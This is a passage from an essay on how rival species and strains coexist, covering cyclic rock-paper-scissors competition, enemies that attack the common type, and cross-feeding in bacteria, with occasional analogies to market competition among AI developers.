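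Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 2.5, and that A makes up almost the whole population. C then grows at a rate of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, while B shrinks at a rate of 1.5. If C starts at a tenth of full abundance, it takes over after about 4.6 units of time, while B falls to a thousandth. B beats C, so B rises next, but starting from a thousandth it needs about 14 units of time, and A meanwhile falls to a billionth. Each turn lasts three times as long as the one before, and the rarest type gets far rarer each time. In a population of ten million, a type at a billionth of full abundance has almost certainly died out. Once A is gone, B displaces C and stays dominant, because only A can beat B.

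The factor of three is $(\beta-1)/(1-\alpha)$. It is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 2, meaning that a type does more harm to its rivals, on average, than to itself. If $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 2, the swings shrink and the three types settle into a steady mix. The basic invasion test gives the same result in both cases. If we remove A, B displaces C, and a few individuals of A can then invade B. The same is true of the other two types, so each can invade when rare. But the test assumes that the remaining types can coexist without the one we removed, and here they can't.

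*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) derives equations of this kind from individual acts of killing and reproduction. When killing and reproduction are equally fast, $\alpha+\beta$ is always 3 and the cycles widen. In a well-mixed population of limited size, the average time until two types die out is roughly proportional to the number of individuals. Frequent mutation can prevent these extinctions by replenishing rare types. With the same equal rates of killing and reproduction, the steady mix is stable if each type mutates into each of the others at a rate above 1/24 per unit of time.

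When the advantages are unequal, the type with the weakest attack can be the most likely to survive. Suppose that, in a version of the model where winners directly replace losers, A is slow to displace B. B then stays common and keeps down C, which threatens A. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* reports that the weakest strain also did best among engineered *E. coli* strains that each make a different toxin and attack each other in a circle.

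### How much movement the cycle can bear

Kerr's plates were either static or scrambled once a day. To find out what happens in between, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated three types on a square grid. An individual can kill a neighbour of the type it beats, reproduce into an empty site next to it, or move by swapping places with a neighbour or stepping into an empty site. If it moves at rate $\varepsilon$ and the grid has $N$ sites, its mobility is

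$$M = \frac{2\varepsilon}{N}.$$

$M$ is proportional to the share of the grid that one individual typically explores per unit of time. When killing and reproduction both happen at rate 1, all three types persist if $M$ is below $(4.5 \pm 0.5) \times 10^{-4}$. Above that level, two die out. Because the types are evenly matched in this model, each has the same chance of surviving.

The threshold comes from the rotating spirals in which the types chase each other at low mobility. The distance between spiral arms is proportional to the square root of $M$, so ten times the mobility puts the arms about 3.2 times as far apart. At $M = 3 \times 10^{-5}$ the arms are 0.21 of the grid's width apart, and at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ they are 0.65 apart. Once the distance reaches about 0.8, the pattern no longer fits on the grid, and one type takes over.

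Since $N$ is in the denominator, a larger grid allows more movement. On a grid of 200 by 200 sites, an individual can move about nine times per unit of time before the cycle collapses, and on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 it can move about 225 times. The threshold also depends on the pace of competition, and if reproduction is much slower than killing, it falls in proportion to the rate of reproduction. Chance would eventually eliminate two types from any finite grid, but the three types "persist" below the threshold in the sense that the expected time until this happens grows much faster than the grid does.

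Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that the threshold would be about 500 square micrometres per second in a Petri dish ten centimetres across. *E. coli* can exceed 1,000 in very soft jelly, so the researchers predicted that, in a future experiment, swimming bacteria would lose the diversity that Kerr's team saw in bacteria on a firmer surface.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the network. Lowell (2021), in *Graph topology determines coexistence in the rock-paper-scissors system*, ran the same game on a flat grid with its opposite edges joined and on a grid wrapped into a sphere. Individuals had the same kind of neighbourhood on both, but the threshold was about $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ on the joined grid and $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$ on the sphere. Lowell defines the rates differently, so only the ratio of about two is comparable with the earlier work. On the joined grid, the types can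 form three bands that chase each other around without all three meeting at a point. Lowell proved that such bands cannot form on a sphere.

Long-distance links can be more damaging. Szolnoki and colleagues describe networks in which most links are local but a few permanent shortcuts join distant individuals. With enough shortcuts, the numbers of each type swing so widely that all but one always die out, even though most links are still local.

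### Colicins inside mice

In 2004, Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley, who also co-authored Kerr's experiment, tested the cycle in living animals. They gave 72 mice the antibiotic streptomycin to clear out the gut bacteria most like *E. coli*, then gave each mouse a producer, sensitive or resistant strain. They ran two experiments, each with a different colicin and 12 cages of three mice, with one mouse per cage starting with each type. The mice in each cage mingled freely, and the researchers identified the bacteria in their droppings for up to 12 weeks.

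One strain almost always dominated each mouse, but the dominant strain often changed. In the experiment with colicin E1, the changes followed the circle, and the statistical test supported all three steps. With colicin E2, the data supported two steps but were too sparse to show that the sensitive strain displaced the resistant one. The researchers then put a mouse carrying the sensitive strain into cages where only the resistant strain was left. The sensitive strain took over in 11 of 16 mice, a result just short of statistical significance.

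The mouse experiment is better evidence for the cycle than for coexistence. Strains disappeared quickly from each mouse and more slowly from each cage, and by the seventh week the E1 producer was gone from all but two cages. Kirkup and Riley suggested that each mouse acted as one well-mixed patch, so each cage had only three patches, far fewer than Kerr's plates. Szolnoki and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that movement between mice was enough to preserve diversity, which is more optimistic than the results support.

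Other researchers doubted the experiment from the start. Blackman, in *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*, reported that they "remain to be convinced". The antibiotic had removed many of the bacteria that an invading strain would normally face. *Deciphering the Role of Colicins during Colonization of the Mammalian Gut* describes a later experiment in healthy mice with their gut bacteria intact, in which a strain of *E. coli* that naturally makes colicin did not need it to persist. This suggests that colicin may matter less in an ordinary gut than the experiments with a cleared gut imply, though it does not disprove the cycle.

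### Lizards that take turns

Male side-blotched lizards near Merced, California, have orange, blue or yellow throats. According to the New York Times (2026), Barry Sinervo had been tracking them for years when he realised, while talking with his colleague Curtis Lively, that the three types compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Blue males closely guard one or two females, which keeps out yellow males. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak matings with the females of orange males, who have too much ground to watch. Sinervo and Lively published a model of the cycle in 1996.

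*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) estimates how well each lizard colour does against the others, using yearly counts from 1990 to 2013 and counts from three other outcrops that Sinervo's team had stocked with lizards. It finds that when any colour is common, both of the others do better. This is like having both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ below 1, so the colours could coexist without spatial separation. Under average conditions, the mix would settle within about eight years at roughly 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow. Hot summers and changes in population density keep shifting this balance, which helps to explain why the colours still rise and fall over four to five years.

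These estimates assume that each colour has its own gene variant. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants, one for orange and one shared by blue and nearly all yellow males. They think a male with the shared variant turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. This flexibility made the cycle more robust in simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations. A model with three variants lost at least one in 91 per cent of runs, while a model with two variants, in which 40 per cent of the males with the shared variant became yellow, lost a variant in only 3 per cent. Lizards that can switch strategies keep a strategy available even when it is rare, and companies may be able to do the same.

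Even so, Corl and colleagues note that the species has lost its three-colour system eight times in different parts of its range, and that examples of such cycles in other species are rare. Lund University's *Hulk lizard knocks out ancient colour palette* reports that white, yellow and orange throats coexisted in populations of the European common wall lizard for millions of years, until a bright green, aggressive form wiped out several of the colours. The wall lizards' colours may never have formed a cycle, but a cycle would not have protected them against a type that beat all three.

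### A cycle and slow mixing

When rivals harm each other more than themselves, as in Kerr's strains, coexistence needs both a real cycle of advantage and slow mixing. In such a cycle, each competitor gains at the expense of the next, and the last gains at the expense of the first, so different strengths alone are not enough. AI developers might form one. Firms that publish their methods might outgrow secretive ones, because secrecy is costly. Copiers might outgrow the firms that publish, and secretive firms might outgrow copiers by giving them nothing to copy. To establish this, we would need to see market share shift this way at all three steps. Researchers have better evidence of cycles among strategies in games.

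When mixing is slow, changes in one place take a long time to affect the rest. Software spreads quickly because a developer can offer a new model to customers in many countries on the same day, and customers can often switch suppliers without moving anything physical. A cycle among developers would therefore probably resemble Kerr's flask more than his static plate, unless something such as a national barrier separated their markets.

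Without a cycle, separation only produces different local winners. If Kerr's team had put just the sensitive and resistant strains on a static plate, the sensitive strain would have spread from its patches until it covered the plate, because nothing there could beat it. If each strain were sealed in its own dish, both could survive, but neither would tend to recover from rarity, and joining the dishes would start the competition that separation had postponed.

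## Fish, trees and bacteria whose enemies attack the common type

An enemy can help a rare competitor recover if it concentrates on whichever competitor is common, because a type that spreads then draws more attacks and a type that dwindles escapes most of them. Keeping competitors apart does not help a rare one recover. The serpentine wildflowers also grew faster when rare, probably because the species had different needs. With enemies that concentrate on the common type, two competitors can both recover from rarity even if they need exactly the same things.

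### Fish that bite from the left or the right

*Perissodus microlepis*, a cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, eats scales it tears from the sides of other fish. Its mouth bends to the left or to the right, which lets it strike from behind, where the victim is less likely to see it. Fish with right-bending mouths take scales from the victim's left side, and fish with left-bending mouths take them from the right. The two forms eat the same food in the same places, so it is not obvious why neither has replaced the other.

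In 1993 the Japanese biologist Michio Hori proposed that prey guard the side from which most attacks come, so the rarer form of scale-eater catches them off guard. McKinnon, in *Lessons From Lake Tanganyika's Scale Eating Fish*, describes how Hori towed a prey fish behind a boat, caught the scale-eaters that struck it, and found that the side they struck always matched the bend of the mouth. Hori could also tell from the pores on a scale which side of the victim it came from, and the scales in the fishes' stomachs showed the same match. Scars on the prey supported his explanation, because they showed that the rarer form had landed more successful bites. The majority form changed about every two and a half years, and the advantage passed to whichever form was then rarer. *A comprehensive overview of the developmental basis and adaptive significance* (Raffini and Meyer, 2018) reports that only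 about a fifth of attacks succeed, so the prey's watchfulness could easily matter.

Researchers at the University of Basel later tested the idea in cages on the lake bed, six to nine metres down. Every cage held the same number of prey and scale-eaters, but some cages had only one form of scale-eater and others had equal numbers of both. *Mouth dimorphism in scale-eating cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika advances individual fitness* (Indermaur et al., 2018) reports that attacks were more likely to succeed in the mixed cages. This shows that scale-eaters do better in an even mixture than when all of them have the same form. The experiment did not measure how much a form gains from being rare, because no cage contained a form in a small minority. McKinnon writes that the study supports frequency dependence unequivocally, but the design does not justify so strong a conclusion.

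### How the shares settle, and why they can swing

A small model shows what Hori's explanation implies. Suppose a population consists of types A and B, and let $p$ be the share of A. Their fitness, meaning how fast each multiplies from one generation to the next, is

$$w_A = 1.2 - 0.6p, \qquad w_B = 1.2 - 0.4(1-p).$$

Each type does worse as its own share rises. In the next generation, A's share is

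$$p' = \frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_B}.$$

When A is very rare, its fitness is close to 1.2 and B's is close to 0.8, so A gains. When B is very rare, B has 1.2 against A's 0.6. The shares stop changing when the two are equally fit, which means $1.2 - 0.6p = 0.8 + 0.4p$, or $p = 0.4$. A settles below half because it suffers more from its own abundance. If both types suffered equally, they would settle at one half, as the fish roughly do. (Fitness here is only a comparison between the types. At $p = 0.4$ both have a fitness of 0.96, and something outside the model has to determine the total population.)

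If A's share starts at 0.8, A's fitness is 0.72 and B's is 1.12, so A's share falls to 0.72 in one generation. Near 0.4, the gap shrinks by about a quarter each generation, so the share approaches 0.4 without overshooting.

A delay in the enemies' response changes this. Suppose A starts at 0.1 and the enemies respond to its share six generations earlier. A's share reaches 0.4 after six generations, but the enemies are still responding to a time when A was rare, so A continues to spread and peaks at about 0.70 in the twelfth generation. By then the enemies are responding to the time when A's share passed 0.4, and A starts to decline. It will overshoot on the way down for the same reason. In this model, small swings die away if the lag is five generations or less and persist if it is six or more.

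Hori's group looked for such swings by buying fish from village fishermen at the southern end of the lake almost every year from 1988 to 2018. *Dynamics of Laterality in Lake Tanganyika Scale-Eaters Driven by Cross-Predation* (2019) reports cycles of 3.9 years in *P. microlepis* and 4.1 years in its close relative *P. straeleni*. The share of each form almost always stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, and sampling error alone could produce most of that range. If the true share were always one half, samples of the average yearly size would usually fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 for *P. microlepis* (132 fish) and between about 0.37 and 0.63 for *P. straeleni* (57 fish). The evidence for real cycles is therefore their regular timing, which a statistical test supported in both species. *An Evolutionary Hypothesis of Binary Opposition in Functional Incompatibility about Habenular Asymmetry* reports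 wider swings in the earlier records, from 0.35 to 0.65.

The lag may come partly from the prey, which also have left and right forms. The scale-eaters mostly caught prey of the opposite form, so when one form of scale-eater is common, the prey it catches most easily should become scarcer over the generations, which eventually favours the other form. Hori's group caught 53 attacking *P. microlepis* together with their victims and calculated an odds ratio of 26 in favour of opposite forms. If both forms were about equally common among predators and prey, this means that about five pairs in six were opposites, not that such attacks were 26 times as frequent, as the paper states. The group could not tell how much of the frequency dependence comes from this effect and how much from watchfulness.

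The fish may also fit a two-type model less neatly than the textbooks suggest. Kusche, Lee and Meyer (2012), in *Mouth asymmetry in the textbook example of scale-eating cichlid fish*, concluded that the population does not divide into two discrete forms. Raffini and Meyer describe evidence that feeding experience affects how far the head bends, so part of any change in the shares of the two types could come from how individual fish develop rather than from selection.

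### Fungi that thin out common trees

Tropical forests can hold hundreds of tree species with similar needs. In the early 1970s, the ecologists Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell each suggested that specialised insects and diseases help these species coexist. A fungus that attacks one species spreads easily where that species is crowded, so seedlings of common trees die more often and leave room for others.

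Bagchi, Gallery and colleagues tested this idea in one hectare of forest in Belize (*Pathogens and insect herbivores drive rainforest plant diversity and composition*, 2014). They set up 36 stations, each with three traps for falling seeds and four plots where seedlings could grow. Every week for 17 months, they sprayed one plot at each station with water, one with an insecticide and the other two with different fungicides. They measured diversity by the *effective number of species*, which is one divided by the sum of each species' squared share. Two equally common species give 2, while two species with shares of 90 and 10 per cent give 1.2.

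In the plots sprayed with water, the effective number of species was twice as high among seedlings as among the seeds in the traps. The fungicide Amistar lowered the number among seedlings by about 16 per cent. The other fungicide and the insecticide also lowered it, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Even with Amistar, the number was about 1.7 times as high among seedlings as among seeds, so the fungi that Amistar suppressed explain only part of the increase.

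To check that the fungi reduced survival more where seeds were denser, the researchers compared the logarithm of the number of seedlings with the logarithm of the number of seeds. If the same fraction of seeds survives at every density, the slope is 1. If the slope is 0.8, ten times as many seeds produce only 6.3 times as many seedlings. Of the 18 species with enough data, 13 had slopes below 1 in the plots sprayed with water. Only three of these slopes were clearly below 1 individually, but the average slope across species was clearly below 1. In the plots sprayed with Amistar, the average was no longer distinguishable from 1.

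Crowding reduced survival most in the species that produced the most seeds. The Scientist quotes Keith Clay, a plant ecologist who was not involved in the work, as saying that "the more common a plant is, the more aggressively it is attacked." This may not hold everywhere, since Bagchi and colleagues mention two studies over larger areas that suggested the opposite. If enemies hold back rare species more than common ones, they may be the reason those species are rare.

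Insecticide raised the number of seedlings 2.7-fold and changed which species were common, but had little effect on diversity. The insects killed some species much more than others, largely regardless of crowding. They therefore changed the fitness differences between species, whereas the fungi acted as a stabilising mechanism.

Bagchi and colleagues also simulated the seedling community. When they gave every species the survival rate it would have without neighbours of its own kind, the simulated plots had far fewer effective species than the real ones. Including the effect of crowding by the same species brought the simulation closer to the real plots. The experiment covered only the step from seed to seedling, so it did not show whether a tree species that becomes rare in the forest recovers. The researchers expected the effect to build up over time and called for similar experiments in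 other forests.

### Viruses that kill the winner

Viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, are often very specialised. In the 1990s, the Norwegian microbiologist Frede Thingstad developed a model of what this does to a mixed community, which biologists call *kill the winner*. For one type of bacterium with its own virus, a simple version is

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = B\,(\mu - \beta V), \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = V\,(m\beta B - \delta).$$

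$B$ and $V$ are the numbers of bacteria and viruses in a millilitre of water. The bacteria grow at rate $\mu$, $\beta$ measures how readily a virus infects them, each infection releases $m$ new viruses, and viruses decay at rate $\delta$. Neither number changes when

$$B^* = \frac{\delta}{m\beta}, \qquad V^* = \frac{\mu}{\beta}.$$

The growth rate $\mu$ does not appear in $B^*$, so a type that grows faster supports more viruses but does not become more common. Suppose each infection releases 100 viruses, $\beta$ is $10^{-8}$ millilitres an hour and a tenth of the viruses decay every hour. If the bacteria grow at a rate of 1 an hour, each millilitre holds about 100,000 bacteria and 100 million viruses. If they grow at 0.5 an hour, it still holds about 100,000 bacteria, but only 50 million viruses.

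By Tilman's rule, the bacterium that survives on the least nutrient would displace all the others. A virus that infects it prevents this by limiting its numbers, which leaves nutrient for a second type. That type's own virus limits it in turn, and more types can establish themselves in the same way until too little nutrient remains for the next one.

*Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* lists "kill the winner" among the less studied patterns. The simple model also ignores evolution, although bacteria can evolve resistance and viruses can overcome it.

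### Two kinds of arms race

In one kind of arms race, each side accumulates improvements. A bacterium evolves resistance to the current virus, and its descendants replace the rest of the population. A virus that can infect both the new and the old bacteria then replaces the other viruses, and so on. Each replacement, called a *selective sweep*, removes variety because the winners all descend from one successful mutant. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* adds that the drawbacks of these improvements could accumulate and eventually drive one side extinct.

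In the other kind, enemies adapt to whatever is common and become worse at attacking what was common before. A virus that gets better at infecting one type of bacterium gets worse at infecting another. The common type declines, a previously rare type spreads, and then the viruses that can infect that type increase. Biologists call this *fluctuating selection*. It can preserve diversity if the rare types don't die out when their numbers are lowest.

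Researchers distinguish accumulating improvements from fluctuating selection by testing whether stored viruses from one date can infect bacteria from another. If improvements accumulate, later viruses can still infect much older bacteria, whereas under fluctuating selection they are best at infecting bacteria from the recent past. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes fluctuating selection in horse chestnut leaves, where viruses were less likely to infect bacteria from four months earlier.

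According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, early laboratory experiments with *E. coli* lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles of resistance and counter-adaptation. The bacteria then changed the surface molecule that the virus attached to, and the virus could not adapt.

The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus called Φ2 kept coevolving for longer. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes Buckling and Rainey's experiment with this pair, published in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage* (2002), as an arms race in which the bacteria came to resist more viruses and the viruses came to infect more bacteria. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that these gains slowed in the same pair,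 while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. They attributed the slowdown to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist. Some populations did contain bacteria that resisted every virus and viruses that could infect every bacterium, so a lack of suitable mutations did not hold the rest back.

Other pairs have followed a similar course. *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* reports accumulating improvements during the first ten transfers to fresh broth and fluctuating selection from the twelfth to the thirtieth. It also mentions an experiment with another *Pseudomonas* species in which one of three populations accumulated improvements and the other two showed signs of fluctuating selection. The outcome can therefore vary between populations of the same pair.

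Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that fluctuating selection weakened when the bacteria had more nutrients. The *P. fluorescens* pair showed fluctuating selection in soil, where nutrients are scarcer than in laboratory broth, probably because resistance and infectivity reduce fitness more there. Plentiful food may therefore favour the kind of arms race that removes diversity.

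### What the Red Queen hypothesis claims

Biologists often use "Red Queen dynamics" as another name for fluctuating selection, but the original idea was broader. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued from fossils that, within a group of related organisms, an old lineage is about as likely to go extinct as a new one. He proposed that every species has to keep adapting because its rivals, prey and parasites are adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

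Van Valen proposed the hypothesis to explain a steady rate of extinction, so it does not imply that all competitors survive. It also does not imply that rare types have an advantage, and it is compatible with both kinds of arms race. If AI developers have to keep improving just to hold their market share, we cannot infer from that how many of them will be left.

### Enemies that cannot keep competitors plural

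Enemies protect diversity only if they are specialised. Suppose the two bacteria in the kill-the-winner example share one virus, which infects both equally easily. The faster type supports 100 million viruses per millilitre. At that density the slower type dies at a rate of 1 per hour but grows at only 0.5 per hour, so it disappears even if there is plenty of food. A shared enemy can therefore make one type exclude another even when the two don't compete for anything.

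The enemies also have to attack a larger fraction of a type when it is common than when it is rare. An enemy that kills 100 individuals of every type each year takes a tenth of a population of 1,000 but all of a population of 100. It harms rare types most, just as a regulation that costs every company the same amount harms small companies most. Even an enemy that responds to the common type may respond too late, which can make the numbers of each type swing up and down. If the population is small, a rare type can die out during these swings.

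Finally, any defence that protects a competitor from all its enemies must also make it worse at competing for resources. Suppose a bacterium evolves resistance to every virus without any loss of growth. If it could already live on less nutrient than the others, it spreads until too little is left for them. If resistance makes it need more nutrient, it leaves enough for the types that can live on less, and viruses limit their numbers.

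An antitrust authority that watches the largest firm, or attackers who look for flaws in the most widely used system, could act as such an enemy among AI developers. A flaw that many models share would resemble the shared virus and do the most damage to the developers least able to absorb it. Just as well-fed bacteria seem better able to bear the burden of resistance, the richest developer may be able to afford a defence against every kind of attack at once.

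## Bacteria that live on what their rivals release

Enemies help a rare competitor by holding back the common one. A common competitor can also help a rare one directly, by releasing something that the rare one eats. Ecologists call this *cross-feeding*, and it is widespread among bacteria, which often release food they have only partly broken down.

### Two lineages from one ancestor

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain and kept them in the same conditions. Every morning, researchers move about 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations, and then starve until the next morning. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample so that they can later revive it and make bacteria from different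 dates compete. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment had reached 82,000 generations when it restarted at Michigan State University in September 2025, after a period in Texas.

By generation 6,500, the *E. coli* population Ara−2 contained two lineages, L and S, which form large and small colonies on certain plates. L grows faster on glucose. S survives starvation better and makes better use of acetate, which *E. coli* releases when it grows quickly on glucose. According to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, both lineages are still present and evolving.

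*Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria* describes a test of this feeding link. Researchers grew an L clone for 24 hours and found acetate in the liquid it left behind. After an S clone grew in that liquid, they could no longer detect acetate.

In 2000, Daniel Rozen and Lenski showed that each type increases when it is rare, as the invasion test requires. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* explains why. L releases a lot of acetate when it is common, which helps S recover, and L can recover when S is common by growing faster on the glucose.

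Suppose L has the uptake rate and losses of species A in the earlier example of Tilman's rule, and S has those of species B. On glucose alone, L would displace S, which shrinks by 0.02 a day at the glucose level L leaves. Now suppose L also releases acetate, which only S can use, at an uptake rate of 0.04. If acetate builds up to 1 unit while L grows alone, S gains 0.04 a day from it, enough to grow by a net 0.02 a day. L can also invade S, just as A could invade B. Once both are established, L holds glucose at 2 units and S holds acetate at 0.5. Two resources now limit growth, although the researchers supply only glucose.

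Coexistence could end if L became able to use acetate as well as S does without getting worse on glucose, because S would then have no resource on which it was the better competitor. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that no third strain able to replace both appeared in more than 14,000 generations. The proposed explanation is that *E. coli* cannot easily get better at growing on one of the two foods without getting worse on the other. This is the same kind of strong trade-off that kept the generalist out in the section on wildflowers.

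S needed several mutations before it could live this way. Plucain, Hindré and colleagues (2014), in *Epistasis and allele specificity in the emergence of a stable polymorphism*, reconstructed the history of the S lineage and found that three mutations, all affecting genes that regulate other genes, were together enough to give it an advantage that depended on its frequency.

The two lineages' roles then kept changing. In *Ecological and evolutionary dynamics of coexisting lineages during a long-term experiment* (2012), Le Gac, Plucain and colleagues revived frozen L and S clones from different generations. Clones from the same generation generally did better when rare. But L clones could invade S clones from earlier or later generations, while S clones could invade L clones only from earlier generations. So if S had stopped evolving, it could not have re-entered a population of later L clones.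 L also seemed to be encroaching on S's resources. The pair had lasted more than 30,000 generations because S kept adapting.

*Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* describes an experiment in which researchers grew an S clone from about generation 6,500 without L, in 12 cultures, for nine days (about 60 generations). A new large-colony type appeared in two of the cultures. This suggests that the conditions in the flask favour having two types but don't guarantee a place for any particular lineage.

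### How often coexistence evolved

In 2017, Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals through 60,000 generations. Sequencing each population as a mixture let them track the share of every common mutation over time. They found that long-lasting coexistence had arisen spontaneously in most populations. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that two lineages coexisted for tens of thousands of generations in nine of the twelve.

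The evidence for this is a difference in timing. New mutations kept spreading through one entire lineage without spreading through the whole population. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* explains that ordinary competition between beneficial mutations can hardly produce such a large difference, so the lineages probably affected each other ecologically. The paper claims, more cautiously, that lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations in "some populations". Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016), in *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*, had found deep, lasting splits in only two populations, Ara−2 and Ara−6. They sequenced individual clones, which can easily miss a rare lineage.

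The sequences show that lineages lasted, but not that cross-feeding was the reason in all nine populations. Coexistence also took a long time to evolve. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that new lineages took about 16,000 generations on average to form in Lenski's experiment, or more than six years of daily transfers, and that none formed in its own 3,000-generation experiment with other bacteria. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* concludes that stable coexistence may be less general than the *E. coli* results suggest.

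Cross-feeding does not always last. The liquid in Lenski's flasks contains citrate, which *E. coli* cannot normally use when oxygen is present. In one population, a lineage evolved to use it. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, found that the citrate users released C4-dicarboxylates, which the remaining bacteria ate. The bacteria that could not use citrate also started growing sooner each morning, so for a time they had the glucose to themselves. They persisted for more than 10,000 generations and did better when rare, but they became worse at competing for glucose and eventually died out.

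### Many species on one food

Natural communities can contain many more than two lineages. In 2018, Joshua Goldford and colleagues published an experiment in which they grew bacteria from soil and plants on a single carbon source, moving a small sample to fresh liquid every two days. Several species survived in each culture, although Tilman's rule for one resource predicts only one survivor. The researchers reproduced the pattern with a model in which every species releases by-products that others can use.

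*Nutrient dominance governs the assembly of microbial communities in mixed nutrient environments*, a later study by the same group, reports that communities grown on the same carbon source contained similar bacterial families, but the genera within those families varied a lot. The food therefore determined which broad roles existed, while the starting mixture and chance probably did more to determine which bacteria filled them. The communities went through ten transfers, or about 70 generations, and experiments of this length show which species can live together before much evolution has taken place.

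Coexistence on one carbon source could have other causes, such as toxins or clumps of cells that separate the species. Sulheim, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species*, tested alternative stabilising mechanisms and ruled them out for one group of four species. The four coexisted in all 31 environments they tried, each with one or two carbon sources. In computer models, coexistence was most robust when species differed strongly in how well they took up each resource and could grow on what their partners released. Cross-feeding therefore worked with niche partitioning, as it does in L and S.

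### Costly functions that most species lose

L and S can each live alone on glucose, but some other bacteria cannot live without their neighbours. In 2012 Jeffrey Morris, Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed the *Black Queen hypothesis* to explain why. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid the queen of spades. Some useful functions use up a cell's resources and are leaky, meaning that the cell cannot keep all the benefit. If enough neighbours perform such a function, a cell that loses the genes for it saves those resources and still gets much of the benefit. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* calls the cells that keep the function helpers and those that lose it beneficiaries. When helpers become rare, losing the function is no longer an advantage, so some helpers remain.

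A small model shows why the helpers have to keep some of the benefit. Suppose a toxin lowers fitness by 0.5 if nobody removes it, and by less as the share of helpers, $h$, rises. Removing it costs a helper 0.09, but helpers clean their own surroundings first and escape a fifth of the remaining damage. Fitness is then

$$w_{\text{helper}} = 1 - 0.09 - 0.8 \times 0.5\,(1-h), \qquad w_{\text{beneficiary}} = 1 - 0.5\,(1-h).$$

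If everyone helps, helpers have a fitness of 0.91 and mutants that stop helping have 1, so these beneficiaries spread. They stop spreading when helpers are down to a tenth of the population, at which point both types have a fitness of 0.55. Both types persist, but both are worse off than when everyone helped. If the benefit leaks away completely, a helper's fitness is always 0.09 lower than a beneficiary's, so helpers disappear and everyone ends up with a fitness of 0.5.

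Morris and colleagues were thinking of *Prochlorococcus*, the most numerous photosynthetic microbe in the ocean. *Quantification of the coupled dynamics of marine microbes and reactive oxygen species* estimates that it and its relative *Synechococcus* perform up to about half of the ocean's carbon fixation. *Prochlorococcus* has very small cells and a very small genome, which reduces the nutrients it needs. It has also lost catalase, an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide, even though this toxin is present in sunlit surface water. Hydrogen peroxide passes through cell membranes, so a neighbour that destroys it inside its own cell also lowers its level in the surrounding water.

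*Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth* reports that *Prochlorococcus* at the ocean's surface relies on neighbouring microbes to remove hydrogen peroxide. It also reports that the earliest lineage to branch off is relatively resistant to hydrogen peroxide, while later lineages lost that resistance as their genomes shrank. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern can't show that the later lineages lost resistance because doing so saved resources.

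Researchers first credited bacteria that eat organic matter, such as *Alteromonas*, with helping *Prochlorococcus*. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* found that photosynthetic microbes that compete with *Prochlorococcus* also protect it. The paper says it is "impossible to answer" whether these rivals contributed to the original loss of catalase. *Prochlorococcus* outnumbers the rivals that protect it, so a species can depend on others and still dominate.

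### When dependence protects a rival

A competitor that needs what another supplies harms itself by destroying the supplier. This hinders exclusion, but only while the dependent competitor cannot make the substance itself, find another supplier or keep the existing one captive.

The barrier between L and S is a trade-off that stops L from using acetate as well as S does. L cannot easily grow fast on glucose without releasing food that S uses better, and this protects S even though L does not need S. *Prochlorococcus* does need helpers, but several species remove hydrogen peroxide, so it could survive the loss of any one of them. Its dependence protects the helpers as a group but gives little protection to any one species.

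Bacteria also have no foresight. A strain that poisons its supplier gains at once, and if the liquid is well mixed, the later shortage harms every strain that needed the substance, including those that did not attack. Dependence then protects the supplier only if the shortage slows the attackers enough for the supplier to recover. Companies can anticipate the shortage and leave a supplier alone, as rivals that supply each other with computing power might. They can also develop a replacement while they still depend on the supplier.

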